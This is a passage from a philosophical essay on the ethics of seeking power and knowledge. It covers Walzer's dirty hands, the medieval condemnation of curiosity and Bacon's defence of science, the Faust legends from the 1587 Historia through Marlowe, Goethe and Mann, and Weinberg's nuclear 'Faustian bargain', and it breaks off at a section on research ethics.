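Michael Walzer took up this problem in a 1973 essay on "dirty hands", a phrase from the title of a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In one of his examples, a political leader must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the leader should give the order, but that doing so would still be a serious wrong and a good man would know he was guilty.

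This looks contradictory, because it is unclear what the leader is guilty of if he did what he should have done. Walzer's best defence is that a wrong to one person does not disappear when something else outweighs it. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life still owes an explanation to the person he let down. Even so, feeling guilty does little to restrain a leader who expects no punishment, and he can easily learn to display guilt.

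Creighton told Acton that wrongdoing on behalf of an institution is still wrong, but troubles the wrongdoer's conscience less. He suggested that Pope Sixtus IV had approved the Spanish Inquisition as a matter of official routine, though he conceded that the pope probably knew better. Creighton meant this as a reason for leniency, but it is also alarming, because it implies that conscience is weakest in the people who can do the most damage. Goethe's Faust is an example. He rules land reclaimed from the sea, and his order to move an old couple ends in their deaths.

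### If someone worse would hold the power

A second argument for seeking power is that if scrupulous people refuse it, less scrupulous people will have it. Socrates says in Book I of the *Republic* that the greatest penalty for refusing to rule is to be ruled by someone worse. Bernard Williams gave a modern example in 1973, in which George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who lacks his scruples and would do the work with more enthusiasm.

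Accepted without conditions, the argument can justify too much. Someone could use it to defend taking a job as a torturer, on the grounds that the next applicant enjoys the work. At most, the argument supports taking a post in which one can prevent harm, for example by warning people whom the police plan to arrest. If an official has to carry out arrests to keep the post, the argument has to justify those as well.

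It also requires an honest comparison of how the two candidates would behave in office. Suppose a rival would do 10 units of harm a year, and a candidate who judges by her present scruples expects to do 4. She would still be the better choice if holding office doubled her harm to 8, but not if it tripled it to 12. Few people can predict how much holding office would change them. Four-fifths of the students who gained power in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment did what they had said a responsible leader should not do. Her rival may also believe he is the more scrupulous of the two, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

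Each person may be right that someone else would take his place if he resigned, but this argument can fail for a group because there may be too few replacements. Suppose a ministry employs 100 clerks to organise deportations, needs at least 90 to keep going and could find 30 replacements. If one clerk resigns, the deportations continue. If 50 resign, the ministry has only 80 clerks even after hiring every replacement, and it has to stop. Each of the 50 could truthfully say that his resignation alone would change nothing, but if they all stay for that reason, the deportations go ahead.

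## Curiosity as a vice and as a virtue

People often want to know things without wanting power over anyone or having any use for what they learn. For more than a thousand years, Christian writers in Europe called this desire *curiositas* and counted it as a vice. *Curiosity, Forbidden Knowledge, and the Reformation of Natural Philosophy* (Harrison, 2001) traces how curiosity came to be a sin and how defenders of the new science began to turn it into a virtue during the seventeenth century.

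### Forbidden fruit and stolen fire

In Genesis, God lets Adam and Eve eat from every tree in the garden except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. A serpent tells Eve that the fruit will make her like God. She sees that it could make her wise, eats some and gives some to Adam. God punishes them both with lives of pain and toil.

In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods for humans, and Zeus chains him to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver. In *Prometheus Bound*, a play traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, he has also taught people to count, write and mix medicines. Prometheus isn't curious, since he already knows what he passes on.

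Eve is curious, but she also breaks an explicit command, so the story doesn't settle whether wanting to know was wrong in itself. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas considered the argument that the first sin must have been curiosity, because the devil tempted Eve with knowledge. In New Advent's *Question 163. The first man's sin*, an online translation of part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he answers that Adam and Eve wanted knowledge because they wanted to be greater than they were, so the first sin was pride. He says Adam's chief fault was wanting to decide by his own power what was good and evil for him to do.

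Mattering Press' *From Eve to Bluebeard* identifies the plot of Genesis in the fairy tale of Bluebeard, whose wife may open every room in his house except one. She opens that room and finds the bodies of his previous wives. Bluebeard had forbidden her to look in order to protect himself, not her. Whether it is wrong to break a ban on knowledge therefore depends partly on who imposed it and why.

### Augustine and the lust of the eyes

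Aristotle begins his *Metaphysics* by claiming that all men by nature desire to know. His evidence is that we enjoy using our senses, above all sight, even when we have nothing to do. According to Harrison, ancient philosophers did not treat curiosity as a serious vice, though Seneca called the desire to know more than enough a form of intemperance.

Augustine, in *The Confessions of St. Augustin In Thirteen Books*, written around the year 400, also starts from sight but reaches a much harsher conclusion. He notices that people say "see how it sounds" or "see how hard it is" when they use their other senses to find something out. He therefore calls curiosity "the lust of the eyes", a phrase from the New Testament. He distinguishes it from the love of pleasure, which draws people to things that are beautiful, melodious or soft, because curiosity can lead them to seek the opposite just for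 the experience. His example is that people flock to look at a mangled corpse, although it makes them shudder and turn pale.

Augustine uses the word "curiosity" for things as different as strange shows at the theatre, magic, asking God for miracles merely to test him, and research into the secrets of nature by people who "desire nothing but to know". He no longer goes to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but if he rides past such a chase in the country, it may distract him from a serious thought. At home, a lizard catching flies can hold his attention. Such idle thoughts interrupt his prayers.

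Augustine thinks that magic is wrong because it means dealing with demons, and that testing God is an insult. Watching a lizard only distracts him. In all three cases, the person wants knowledge that does not lead to God. Watching a spider does move Augustine to praise its creator, but he is still uneasy because he did not start watching for that reason.

Someone who doesn't share Augustine's religion can accept part of his criticism of curiosity. Drivers who slow down to stare at a crash may delay the ambulance, and wanting only to know does not excuse them. But watching the lizard is harder to condemn. If understanding how an animal hunts is worth something in itself, Augustine has to weigh it against the interrupted prayer, which is not necessarily more important every time.

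He also came to doubt that learning makes people good. He regretted having argued that studying the liberal arts would lead to divine wisdom, because many learned people are not holy and many holy people have little education.

### Aquinas on wanting to know in the wrong way

In New Advent's *Question 167. Curiosity*, Aquinas says that knowing a truth is good in itself and becomes bad only through some result, as when it makes a person proud or helps him to sin. He judges the desire to know separately, because people can want a good thing in the wrong way.

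New Advent's *Question 166. Studiousness* describes the virtue that governs the desire to know. Aquinas thinks the mind naturally wants to know and needs restraint, while the body dislikes the effort of learning and needs a push. Studiousness supplies both, though he considers the restraint more essential. A student lacks this virtue if she never opens her textbooks, or if she neglects them to read gossip about strangers.

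The pursuit of knowledge can go wrong because of a bad motive. Aquinas mentions people who study to take pride in what they know and people who study in order to sin. A burglar who finds out when a family will be on holiday is studying in order to sin, although the neighbour who waters their plants needs the same dates. Pride gives weaker grounds for complaint. A chemist who works only for fame may still discover a useful drug, and her motive gives patients no reason to regret her work.

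Neglect of duty is another fault. Aquinas quotes Jerome's complaint about priests who abandon the gospels for plays and love songs. A modern case is a father who reads about Byzantine emperors while his small daughter is alone in the bath. He is clearly to blame, but he would be just as much to blame if he had fallen asleep, so his curiosity explains the neglect but is not a separate wrong.

Aquinas also forbids learning from an unlawful source, such as asking demons about the future. Today, a hospital clerk who opens a famous patient's file on a computer also uses a source he has no right to use, even if what he learns is true and he does nothing with it. But Aquinas worried about what demons would do to the inquirer, whereas the clerk wrongs the patient.

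Aquinas says that people who study things beyond their ability easily fall into error. For example, a man might read three papers about cancer and decide to stop his treatment. But banning such study would keep everyone ignorant, because nobody begins a subject already able to master it. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop whom Harrison quotes, thought that even the sharpest mind could not understand the least thing in the world, which would put all science beyond our ability. Aquinas's warning works better as advice about when to act on one's conclusions. The patient can read as much as he likes if he talks to his doctor before stopping the treatment.

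Finally, Aquinas thinks it is wrong to study created things without directing that knowledge towards God. The nearest secular rule is that learning should serve some larger purpose, which would forbid memorising old bus timetables for fun. Most people would call that hobby odd or a waste of time, but not wrong.

Aquinas treats prying into other people's lives separately. He allows people to look into a neighbour's conduct to learn from it, or to correct a fault when charity and their position require it. A teacher may therefore ask how a pupil got her bruises. Aquinas considers it sinful to search for a neighbour's faults in order to despise him, disparage him or merely disturb him. In the encyclopedia article *Studiousness, Virtue of*, Kane names invasion of privacy and illegitimate investigation of secrets as the most common forms of the vice.

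The man who secretly reads his neighbour's diary does not fit this account neatly, because he has no wish to despise or disturb anyone. Aquinas could say that he is wasting his attention on something useless, but the neighbour would complain that he read it without permission. A biographer with permission could read the same diary just as eagerly and wrong nobody, so the eagerness is not what makes the reading wrong. But someone eager to read other people's diaries is more likely to open one he finds on a table.

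### Bacon's defence of science

Warnings against curiosity became common again after the Reformation. John Calvin wrote that people still suffer daily from Eve's disease, because they want to know more than God allows. King James, in a book on demons, described learned men climbing a "slippery" scale of curiosity from the lawful sciences to black magic. Harrison finds that writers often accused their rivals of curiosity. Lambert Daneau, a Calvinist, called pagan natural philosophy "puffed" up and wanted to replace it with a Christian one. Anyone who hoped to expand human knowledge therefore had to show that the new knowledge was not proud, useless, magical or beyond human reach.

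Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, gave the most influential answer in *The Advancement of Learning* (1605) and the preface to *The Great Instauration* (1620). His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Before the Fall, Adam gave the animals their names, which required knowledge of nature, and God did not object.
2. Adam fell because he wanted to judge good and evil for himself, so that he could make his own laws and stop depending on God's.
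3. God made the human mind like a mirror, able to reflect the whole world, so the study of nature is within our abilities.
4. So studying nature did not cause the Fall and does not repeat it.

The second premise is close to what Aquinas had said about Adam's pride. Bacon's contribution was to use it in defence of natural science. The first premise is weaker because Genesis does not say that Adam needed to understand the animals to name them.

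Natural knowledge gives people power over nature, but Bacon thought it could also do harm. Without charity, the Christian love of God and neighbour, to correct it, he thought it contained some of the serpent's venom and made the mind swell. He asked his readers to seek knowledge for "the benefit and use of life", not for pleasure, argument, profit, fame or power. He wrote that angels fell through desire for power and human beings through desire for knowledge, but that charity can never be excessive.

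Charity is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. A kind inventor can be wrong about what will help people, and once he publishes his invention he cannot control what strangers do with it. Other people also can't easily check his motives. Bacon recommended charity for years, and in 1621 he was removed as Lord Chancellor after confessing that he had taken bribes.

Bacon defended science without defending curiosity, since he counted the pleasure of knowing among the wrong motives. He valued experiments that only reveal causes, but largely because he expected them to lead to useful inventions. Thomas Hobbes viewed curiosity more favorably. Harrison recounts that Hobbes treated it as a simple appetite for knowledge and thought that it, like reason, separates people from animals. Hobbes complained about men who respond to every discovery by asking how much money it will bring in, and considered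 them too close to beasts.

Even supporters of curiosity remained wary of it. The chemist Robert Boyle defended it in print as a natural human desire. But when someone invited him to look into a magical glass, he refused, although he had never felt more curious, and he regarded the refusal as his greatest victory over himself.

### Whether the modern age acquitted curiosity

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg thought this change of attitude was essential to modern life. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), he opposed the view that modern ideas such as progress are merely Christian ideas in disguise. He argued that modern people had done something new, which he called self-assertion, when they set out to understand and shape a world they no longer trusted God to have arranged for their benefit. They could hardly do this while studying nature for its own sake remained a sin, so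 they had to stop condemning what he called theoretical curiosity. He wrote its history as a trial in which Augustine had delivered the decisive verdict against it.

Blumenberg traced that verdict to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that, as he understood them, treated the material world as a mistake the soul must escape. Augustine had belonged to a related sect, the Manichaeans, before he became a Christian. Blumenberg called him a "converted Gnostic" who never quite lost his distrust of the world.

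Rivera (2021), in *Blumenberg's Problematic Secularization Thesis*, objects that Augustine feared the world's attractions because he found it beautiful, not because he thought it bad. In *On the Trinity*, Augustine also distinguishes curious people from studious ones. A studious person wants to learn something because of what she already knows and loves, as a gardener might want to know what is killing her roses. A curious person can't bear anything to be unknown. On this reading, Augustine would object to gaping at a roadside corpse but not to the careful study of anatomy. Blumenberg mentions the distinction only in a footnote.

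Rivera seems right about Augustine's reasons, since Augustine praises God for the lizard and the spider. But part of Blumenberg's case still holds, because Augustine condemns people who investigate nature only in order to know, and he says he no longer cares about the courses of the stars. An astronomer who loved astronomy for itself would gain little from being called studious in Augustine's sense, because she would still have to give up her reason for doing it.

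Blumenberg's account is also too narrow, because it concentrates on natural science. From the fifteenth century, collectors filled cabinets with fossils, medals, birds of paradise and supposed unicorn horns. According to Mattering Press, these collectors were more interested in marvelling at the objects than in explaining them, and later bought microscopes as further marvels. In a 2004 book on France and Germany, Neil Kenny showed that people also argued about curiosity in sermons, conduct manuals and plays, and that churches and universities used these arguments to regulate who should try to know what.

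Charles Perrault published his version of Bluebeard in 1697, more than thirty years after the founding of the Royal Society, England's academy of science. He drew the moral that curiosity often leads to regret. Harrison notes that theologians seldom treated curiosity as a particularly female vice, but that poets and playwrights of the period often did. Curiosity therefore became acceptable in astronomers sooner than in wives. Opening other people's letters out of curiosity has never become acceptable.

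### Curiosity as an intellectual virtue

Philosophers now mostly discuss curiosity as a possible intellectual virtue, a character trait that makes someone a good inquirer. Some think it is admirable in itself. Nenad Miščević treats it as the basic intellectual virtue, because it gives people a reason to use the others, such as care and open-mindedness. Elias Baumgarten argued in 2001 that it is a moral virtue too, partly because someone who cares about a friend will want to know how her life is going. He accepted that bad people can be curious, just as they can be brave.

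Curiosity is difficult to classify as a virtue because people can be curious about anything. Ernest Sosa gives the example of counting the grains in a handful of sand, which yields a truth hardly worth having. A poisoner may be sincerely curious about how long a new drug takes to kill, and his curiosity makes him more dangerous without making him a better person.

Lani Watson answers the first problem by defining the virtuously curious person as someone who is characteristically motivated to acquire worthwhile knowledge that she lacks. This excludes the sand example, but people often can't tell in advance what is worth knowing. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy took pride in the uselessness of his work, but much of it was in number theory, which now helps protect bank payments. It would be fairer to ask whether the inquirer had good reason to find the question interesting at the time.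 Hardy had good reason, and that would be true even if nobody had ever used the answers.

The poisoner's question is worthwhile too, because a doctor who treats overdoses needs the same answer. So whether curiosity is a virtue must also depend on the reasons for asking. Many virtue theorists already require the right kind of motive, by which they mean an interest in the truth for its own sake. A student who learns chemistry only to pass an exam is not curious about chemistry. Augustine blamed people for wanting only to know, but on this view someone who never wants knowledge for its own sake lacks a virtue. The poisoner may have this interest in the truth as well, so the requirement must also exclude wicked purposes.

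Neil Manson argued in 2012 that philosophers had concentrated on acquiring knowledge and neglected the virtue of holding back. He drew on ancient critics of curiosity to describe this virtue, "epistemic restraint", which people need when an inquiry would invade someone's privacy, betray trust, create risks or displace something more important. The hospital clerk lacks it, even if his interest in medicine is sincere and admirable.

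The most defensible view is therefore close to Aquinas's account of studiousness, without its theology. Curiosity is an appetite, usually a useful one, and the virtue is governing it well. But it should not be governed too strictly, because someone who looked into a question only after judging it worthwhile would never watch a spider long enough to wonder how its web holds a fly.

Governing curiosity well also means finding things out when one would prefer not to know. A factory owner who suspects that his waste is reaching the village well may avoid testing the water so that he can claim he didn't know. Aquinas called this affected ignorance and thought it made a fault worse rather than excusing it.

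## Faust and the bargain for knowledge and power

The legend of Faust, a German scholar who sells his soul to the devil, is the best-known story about unrestrained curiosity. People now use the phrase "Faustian bargain" for any deal in which someone gives up something of moral worth for knowledge, power or gain and suffers the consequences later. Writers have disagreed for more than four centuries about what Faust did wrong, and about whether he ends up in hell, as in the first printed version, or in heaven, as in the most famous one.

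### The scholar who preferred human knowledge

A real Faust worked as a fortune-teller in Germany in the early sixteenth century. A bishop paid him ten gulden for a horoscope in 1520, and the town of Ingolstadt expelled him in 1528. In 1587 the Frankfurt printer Johann Spies published an anonymous account of his life, the *Historia*, which soon appeared in English. William Rose collects the records of the real Faust in his introduction to *The history of the damnable life and deserved death* (Routledge, 1925), a modernised text of the oldest surviving English version.

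In this book, Faust is a doctor of theology at Wittenberg who throws the Bible aside and prefers to call himself an astrologer and physician. He promises the devil his body and soul in return for 24 years of service from a spirit called Mephostophiles. He writes the contract in his own blood and explains in it that he is making the bargain because he has studied the elements and can learn nothing more from other people. When the 24 years are over, the devil tears him to pieces.

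Spies offered the book as a warning to "presumptuous, inquisitive and godless" people. His word for "inquisitive", *fürwitzig*, was a common German term for the vice that Augustine called *curiositas*. On this view, Faust's offence was to prefer human knowledge to divine knowledge, when scripture already contained everything he needed for salvation.

Rose doubts that Faust cared much about knowledge. He thinks Faust wanted power and pleasure, and points out that the pact first brings him food, wine and women. Shafer (2005), in *The Faust Challenge*, replies that much of the book consists of Faust's questions about the stars, the weather and the origin of the world, and considers his hunger for knowledge noble. Both descriptions fit the text, and the desire for knowledge may go together with the desire for pleasure. Faust questions his spirit about hell, but he also dines on meat and wine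 that the spirit has stolen from dukes and a bishop.

Faust also negotiates badly. In the English version, he first demands that the spirit serve him, bring him whatever he wants and tell him only the truth. When he restates his terms that evening, he asks to become a spirit himself and leaves out the demand for truth. Later, in a passage Shafer translates from the German, Mephostophiles tells him that the world had no beginning, which the author condemns as a lie. So Faust has given up his soul for answers he cannot check, from someone with good reason to deceive him.

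Earlier legends about pacts with the devil usually ended more happily. In one, Theophilus, a sixth-century church administrator, signs a pact to get his job back. He repents and fasts for forty days, and the Virgin Mary retrieves the contract and lays it in his lap while he sleeps. Shafer argues that damnation became the normal ending only in Reformation Germany, where preachers concentrated on human sinfulness and the power of Satan.

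Even in the *Historia*, Faust could still have returned to God's favour through true repentance after signing the contract. He is lost because he has no faith that God would forgive him. In a chapter that another printer added in 1589, a monk urges Faust to repent. Faust answers that he must keep his side of the bargain because the devil has honourably kept his. He is applying the good rule that people should keep their promises to a promise he should never have made.

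### Marlowe's Faustus and Lessing's defence

In about 1590, the English playwright Christopher Marlowe based *Doctor Faustus* on the translated book. His Faustus has mastered philosophy, medicine, law and theology, but they bore him because they leave him a mere man. He has cured whole cities of plague but cannot raise the dead. Magic attracts him because "a sound magician is a demi-god". He plans to surround Germany with a wall of brass and rule as its king.

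Once Faustus has the power, he puts horns on a knight's head, cheats a horse dealer and fetches grapes in winter for a pregnant duchess. Rose treats these episodes as Marlowe's failure to develop the story's possibilities, but they are also a plausible account of what happens to someone who has wanted power without deciding what it is for. In Aristotle's terms, Faustus has gained much cleverness but no practical wisdom. The knowledge he gets is also limited. When he asks who made the world, the spirit who serves him refuses to say.

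Marlowe leaves it unclear whether Faustus could repent. When Faustus calls on Christ to save him, Lucifer tells him that Christ cannot, because Christ is just. Shafer concludes that Marlowe's God is a petty tyrant who destroys Faustus out of jealousy, but Lucifer is not a reliable source on what God will forgive. The two early printed texts also differ on this question by one word. A good angel tells Faustus that it is never too late if he *can* repent in the 1604 edition, and if he *will* in the 1616 edition. The difference matters because Faustus has lost the power to undo his choice if he is unable to repent, whereas he keeps choosing damnation if he is unwilling.

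Marlowe's Faustus shows poor judgement before he meets any devil. In the opening scene he reads in the Bible that the reward of sin is death, and concludes that everyone is doomed. He makes an elementary mistake by stopping halfway through the sentence, which goes on to promise eternal life as a gift from God.

The German dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing planned a play in which Faust would be saved. He published one scene in 1759 and never finished the rest. In Shafer's summary, Lessing reasoned that God could not have given people a passion for knowledge, the noblest of their instincts, only to make them eternally miserable. This is a good reason to think that wanting knowledge is not a sin, but it does not excuse everything people do to get it, just as hunger does not excuse stealing food.

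After Lessing died, his friends described his plan for a Faust play. An angel would put the real Faust to sleep, and the devils would spend the play tempting a phantom. The real Faust could go to heaven because he had done nothing except dream, so Lessing did not have to explain how a guilty Faust could be saved.

### Goethe's wager

Johann Wolfgang von Goethe worked on his *Faust* for most of his adult life. He published the first part in 1808 and finished the second shortly before he died in 1832. He replaced the earlier pact, in which Faust trades his soul for a fixed number of years of service, with a wager. Faust bets that the devil, now called Mephistopheles, can never give him an experience so satisfying that he asks the moment to stay. If he ever does ask, Mephistopheles may take his soul, but Faust expects that never to happen.

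The Faust of 1587 sins by wanting more than God allows, whereas Goethe's Faust would lose his wager with the devil if he became content. In a prologue set in heaven, God accepts that people will go wrong for as long as they strive, and thinks that a good man still has some sense of the right way.

Throughout the play, people who had no part in Faust's bet suffer for his striving. In the first part he seduces a young woman called Gretchen. Her mother dies from a sleeping potion meant to keep the affair secret, and Faust, with Mephistopheles' help, kills her brother in a fight. Gretchen drowns her baby and is condemned to death.

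The wager also gives Faust a reason never to be satisfied with what he has. By the last act of Goethe's *Faust Part II* (translated 2003), he is a very old man who rules a long stretch of coast, which his workers have reclaimed from the sea and turned into meadows, woods and a town. He owns everything he can see from his palace except a hut, a chapel and a few lime trees on the dunes, and those are all he can think about.

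### The deaths of Philemon and Baucis

An elderly couple, Philemon and Baucis, live in the hut. A shipwrecked traveller they once saved has come back to thank them. Philemon shows him the new land with admiration. Baucis remembers hearing cries of pain at night as Faust's men built it, and seeing a canal there in the morning. Faust has offered the couple a farm on the reclaimed land in exchange for their home. Philemon seems tempted, but Baucis doesn't trust ground that used to be sea, and they stay.

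The couple's chapel bell enrages Faust. He wants to build a platform in the lime trees from which he can look at everything he has achieved. He tells Mephistopheles that he is ashamed to say so, and complains that such stubborn resistance makes a man tired of being just. Mephistopheles asks why Faust hesitates, since he has been moving people around for years. Faust tells him to go and push the couple aside, and reminds him of the farm Faust has set apart for them. Mephistopheles replies that they will get over "a little force" once they have settled in, and Faust does not object.

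That night a watchman sees the hut burning. Faust hears him lamenting and is annoyed that his men acted so hastily. Then he thinks he can build a watchtower where the trees stood, and pictures the old couple enjoying their last days in their new house.

Mephistopheles returns with three armed men and explains what happened. Nobody answered when they knocked, so they broke down the door. The couple died of fright. The men killed the traveller when he tried to fight, and coals scattered in the struggle set fire to the straw. All three bodies are burning with the hut. Faust protests, "I wanted them moved, not dead", curses the men and sends them away. Left alone, he says that he gave the order quickly and they carried it out too quickly.

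The introduction to an English edition, *Goethe's Faust*, says that Faust had given different instructions, that the deaths are a hideous surprise to him and that he takes them in his stride. He certainly does take them in his stride, but "different instructions" is generous, because he never told anyone not to use force. His German order, *schafft sie mir zur Seite*, can mean "move them aside" but also suggests "get rid of them".

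Mephistopheles and his men are the killers, and Faust's order does not excuse them, because it did not require them to break down a door at night. But their guilt does not by itself clear Faust, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same death, as when one hires the other to commit a murder.

Faust ordered his men to evict two people who had refused to leave their home. He did not hire anyone to kill them, but the eviction would have been wrong even if everyone had survived. In the original German, he protests that he wanted an exchange and not a robbery. But an exchange needs two willing parties, so the new farm he offered them would have been compensation for the theft of their home.

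Whether Faust is also to blame for the deaths depends on what he could have foreseen. Suppose a landlord with a court order hires an ordinary removal firm, and its van skids and kills a tenant. The landlord would regret the accident but would not be guilty of it. Faust knew much more. The same men had just come home with twenty ships after leaving with two, and Mephistopheles had boasted that war, trade and piracy cannot be separated, so it was reckless to send them to move a frightened old couple in the dark.

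Delegation made that risk easier to ignore. Faust did not have to watch his men break in on the couple, and the men could tell themselves they were carrying out his wishes. A ruler also gives many orders. If each careless order has a 2% chance of causing a death, someone who gives 50 of them has about a 64% chance of causing at least one. Acton held that historians should judge people more strictly the more power they have, and this rule applies well to Faust.

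Faust's good intentions towards humanity do little to justify his order to move the old couple. In his last speech he imagines making room for millions of people, who will live in freedom on land they must defend every day against the sea. He could have argued for moving the couple, with a fair hearing and compensation, if their hut had stood where a dike was needed to save a town. But he wanted the site for the view. The order served his vanity rather than his benevolent project, and he probably found it easy to confuse the two because he thought of the whole coast as his gift to mankind.

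Faust learns nothing from the deaths. A spirit called Care blinds him the same night, and he immediately calls his workers out of bed and declares that only the master's word counts. He tells his overseer to find more labourers by pay, enticement or force. He hears spades and believes his men are draining a swamp, but the digging is for his grave. He describes the free people of the future, says he could ask such a moment to stay, and dies. Mephistopheles has already remarked that the sea will take back the land.

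Angels then carry Faust to heaven, singing that they can save anyone who keeps striving. Shafer sees this as a return to the older, more merciful legends. But unlike Theophilus, who confessed and fasted, Faust never asks anyone to forgive him. Gretchen prays for him, and the angels say that love from above has taken part in his rescue. So Goethe does not claim that striving earns salvation by itself, or that it made Faust's actions right. Faust's salvation does not bring Philemon and Baucis back to life, and a reader can accept that God might forgive him and still think that he wronged them.

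### Faust as a civilisation and as a nation

The German writer Oswald Spengler turned Faust into a theory of history. In *The Decline of the West* (two volumes, 1918 and 1922), he argued that each great culture grows, ages and dies over roughly a thousand years, and that a single idea shapes everything it produces. For ancient Greece, he thought this idea was the finite body, such as a statue one can walk around. He called Western European culture since about the year 1000 "Faustian" because he believed it longed for infinite space, and he saw this longing in Gothic spires, ocean voyages, calculus and long-range guns. In *Man and Technics* (1931), he predicted that Faustian people would become slaves of their own machines.

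Historians have objected that Spengler picked his examples to fit his theory. Chinese fleets reached East Africa in the early fifteenth century, Alexander the Great showed little regard for limits, and Europe produced monks and hermits as well as explorers. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in 1927 that no culture can express only one idea, because any idea that people assert strongly provokes others to assert the opposite.

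Much of Europe's "Faustian" mathematics came from elsewhere, which counts against Spengler's view that cultures barely understand each other. Gerbert, who became Pope Sylvester II in 999, studied in Spain and brought Arabic mathematics to Christian Europe. People later explained his learning by saying he had made a pact with the devil.

Spengler's theory is of little use for deciding whether a bargain is wrong. Faust could have refused his bargain, but if a culture must strive without limit and then decline, nobody in it chose the trade, and advising anyone to refuse it is pointless.

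Thomas Mann connected the story to Germany in his novel *Doktor Faustus* (1947), most of which he wrote in exile in California during the Second World War. His Faust is Adrian Leverkühn, a brilliant, cold composer who fears that composers can now only parody earlier music. He sleeps with a prostitute although she warns him that she has syphilis. Years later he talks with the devil, who may be a hallucination caused by the disease. The devil explains that the infection sealed their agreement, which gives Leverkühn 24 years of inspiration on the condition that he love no one.

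Leverkühn writes great music. Then his small nephew comes to stay, and Leverkühn grows fond of the boy, who dies in agony of meningitis. In 1930 Leverkühn invites his friends to hear his last work, confesses everything and collapses into madness. The narrator, an old schoolfriend, is writing the story down while Allied bombers destroy German cities.

Mann chose well in having Leverkühn give up the ability to love, because a person who loses it may not care that it has gone, whereas he would notice losing money. Leverkühn understands what he has lost only when he breaks the agreement.

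The parallel with Germany is less exact, because Leverkühn knowingly accepts his infection, while a nation does not make choices as one person. Some Germans gained jobs and stolen property from the Nazi government, others opposed it and went to prison, and most of its victims were foreigners who had never agreed to anything. Saying that "Germany sold its soul" can obscure who benefited and who was harmed.

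### Weinberg's bargain

Alvin Weinberg, an American physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, brought the phrase "Faustian bargain" into debates about technology. In a 1972 *Science* article, he wrote that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society". His colleagues could offer a practically inexhaustible supply of energy. In exchange, society would have to guard reactors and radioactive waste more vigilantly, and for longer, than human institutions had ever managed.

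Opponents of nuclear power have quoted the remark ever since, but Weinberg thought the bargain was worth accepting. He spoke for the side making the offer, as Mephistopheles does, but unlike Mephistopheles he openly stated what the other side would have to give in return.

The burden of nuclear waste lasts a very long time. Plutonium-239, one of the most troublesome materials in spent fuel, loses half its radioactivity in about 24,000 years, so about a thousandth remains after 240,000. In 1973 the economist Allen Kneese objected that cost-benefit analysis could not settle whether to impose such a burden, because the people who would bear it had no say. The burden also remains if a country gives up nuclear power. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and still has to look after the waste.

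Refusing nuclear power also harms people. Smoke from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting the Chernobyl accident. A country that turned down Weinberg's offer in 1972 and burned coal instead made a similar trade, in which its citizens got cheap electricity first and lung disease and a warmer climate later.

### The argument without the devil

Weinberg's example shows that a Faustian bargain needs no devil. The general argument against such trades goes as follows:

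1. Some goods are gone permanently once someone has traded them away.
2. In some trades for knowledge or power, the benefit comes first and the price later.
3. What the seeker gains changes the judgement he would use to weigh the price.
4. So he cannot reliably judge the trade at the time he makes it.

The claim about permanent loss is true of the clearest cases, such as the deaths of Philemon and Baucis. But many losses that look permanent are not. A politician who lied to win office can confess and resign, and may slowly regain some people's trust. Theophilus got his contract back, and even the Faust of 1587 could have repented. Believing that a loss is permanent can also do harm, because someone who thinks he is already damned has no reason to stop. And since every choice permanently gives up something, even if only an afternoon, the argument applies only when the loss is also serious.

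Many bargains also bring the benefit before the loss, but this need not be a trap. People who take out a mortgage get the house first and pay for 25 years, and most of them judge the deal well enough. Faust also knew exactly when he would lose his soul. Delay misleads people when they give distant harm too little weight, as Socrates said of pleasures and pains. Someone who treats a harm as a tenth smaller for each year of delay will count 100 units due in 24 years as only about 8. Delay is worse when it shifts the harm to someone else, because the person making the trade then has little reason to correct the mistake.

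The claim about judgement has some support for power, since most of the students who gained power in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment went against their own earlier standards. Knowledge more often improves judgement. Studying infections, for example, makes a surgeon a better judge of whether to operate. Judgement can also change without being corrupted. The philosopher L. A. Paul points out in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, and that it may change what they care about, but few people conclude from this that nobody should have children.

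If all three premises hold and power will distort Faust's judgement next year, he should not rely on noticing and correcting a mistake later. It does not follow that his judgement is bad today, though he may have a different problem now, since he has never held such power and has to guess what it will do to him.

Other people can help with both problems. They may have made the same trade before, or watched someone make it, and what Faust gains does not alter their judgement. The argument is therefore strongest for trades that nobody has made before, and for seekers who can silence their critics. Philemon and Baucis might have lived if Faust had needed a magistrate's permission to move them. Writing down his own limits would not have been enough, because he could have ignored them.

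The argument also doesn't show that anyone should refuse, because a trade that nobody can judge may turn out well. An argument for refusing must show, case by case, that the possible loss is worse than anything the seeker would miss by declining. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Shafer quotes, holds that neither action nor inaction can remove every risk, and that the harms of a ban include lost freedom. The doctor who needs a budget to build a sewer might keep her character intact by refusing the money, but her patients would go on falling ill.

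Goethe's Faust is the best example of this difficulty. Faust's restlessness leads to the deaths of Philemon and Baucis, but it also leads him to drain the marshes, and in reality millions of people live safely on land that the Dutch reclaimed from the sea. Shafer concludes that the quest for knowledge is innocent and only its hasty or arrogant use is evil. This conclusion fits the burning of the couple's hut, which wasn't necessary for building the dikes, but it fits less well when the harm is part of the method, as when Faust's overseers drive his labourers through the night.

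People who defend striving by its results are also biased. Those who grow up on reclaimed land have reason to approve of reclaiming it, and they never meet the people who died digging the canals. The third premise therefore applies to them too, since what they gained from the trade may have changed how they judge it. Baucis, who heard the cries at night, would have given a different account of the harm done to reclaim the land.

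## Whether some questions should not be investigated

Faust's overseers harmed the labourers during the work itself, and scientists have sometimes done the same to the people they studied. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, American public health researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated so they could follow the disease. What they did to the men was wrong, but wanting to know how syphilis develops was not. Doctors could have studied that from the records of patients who fell ill before an effective treatment existed.

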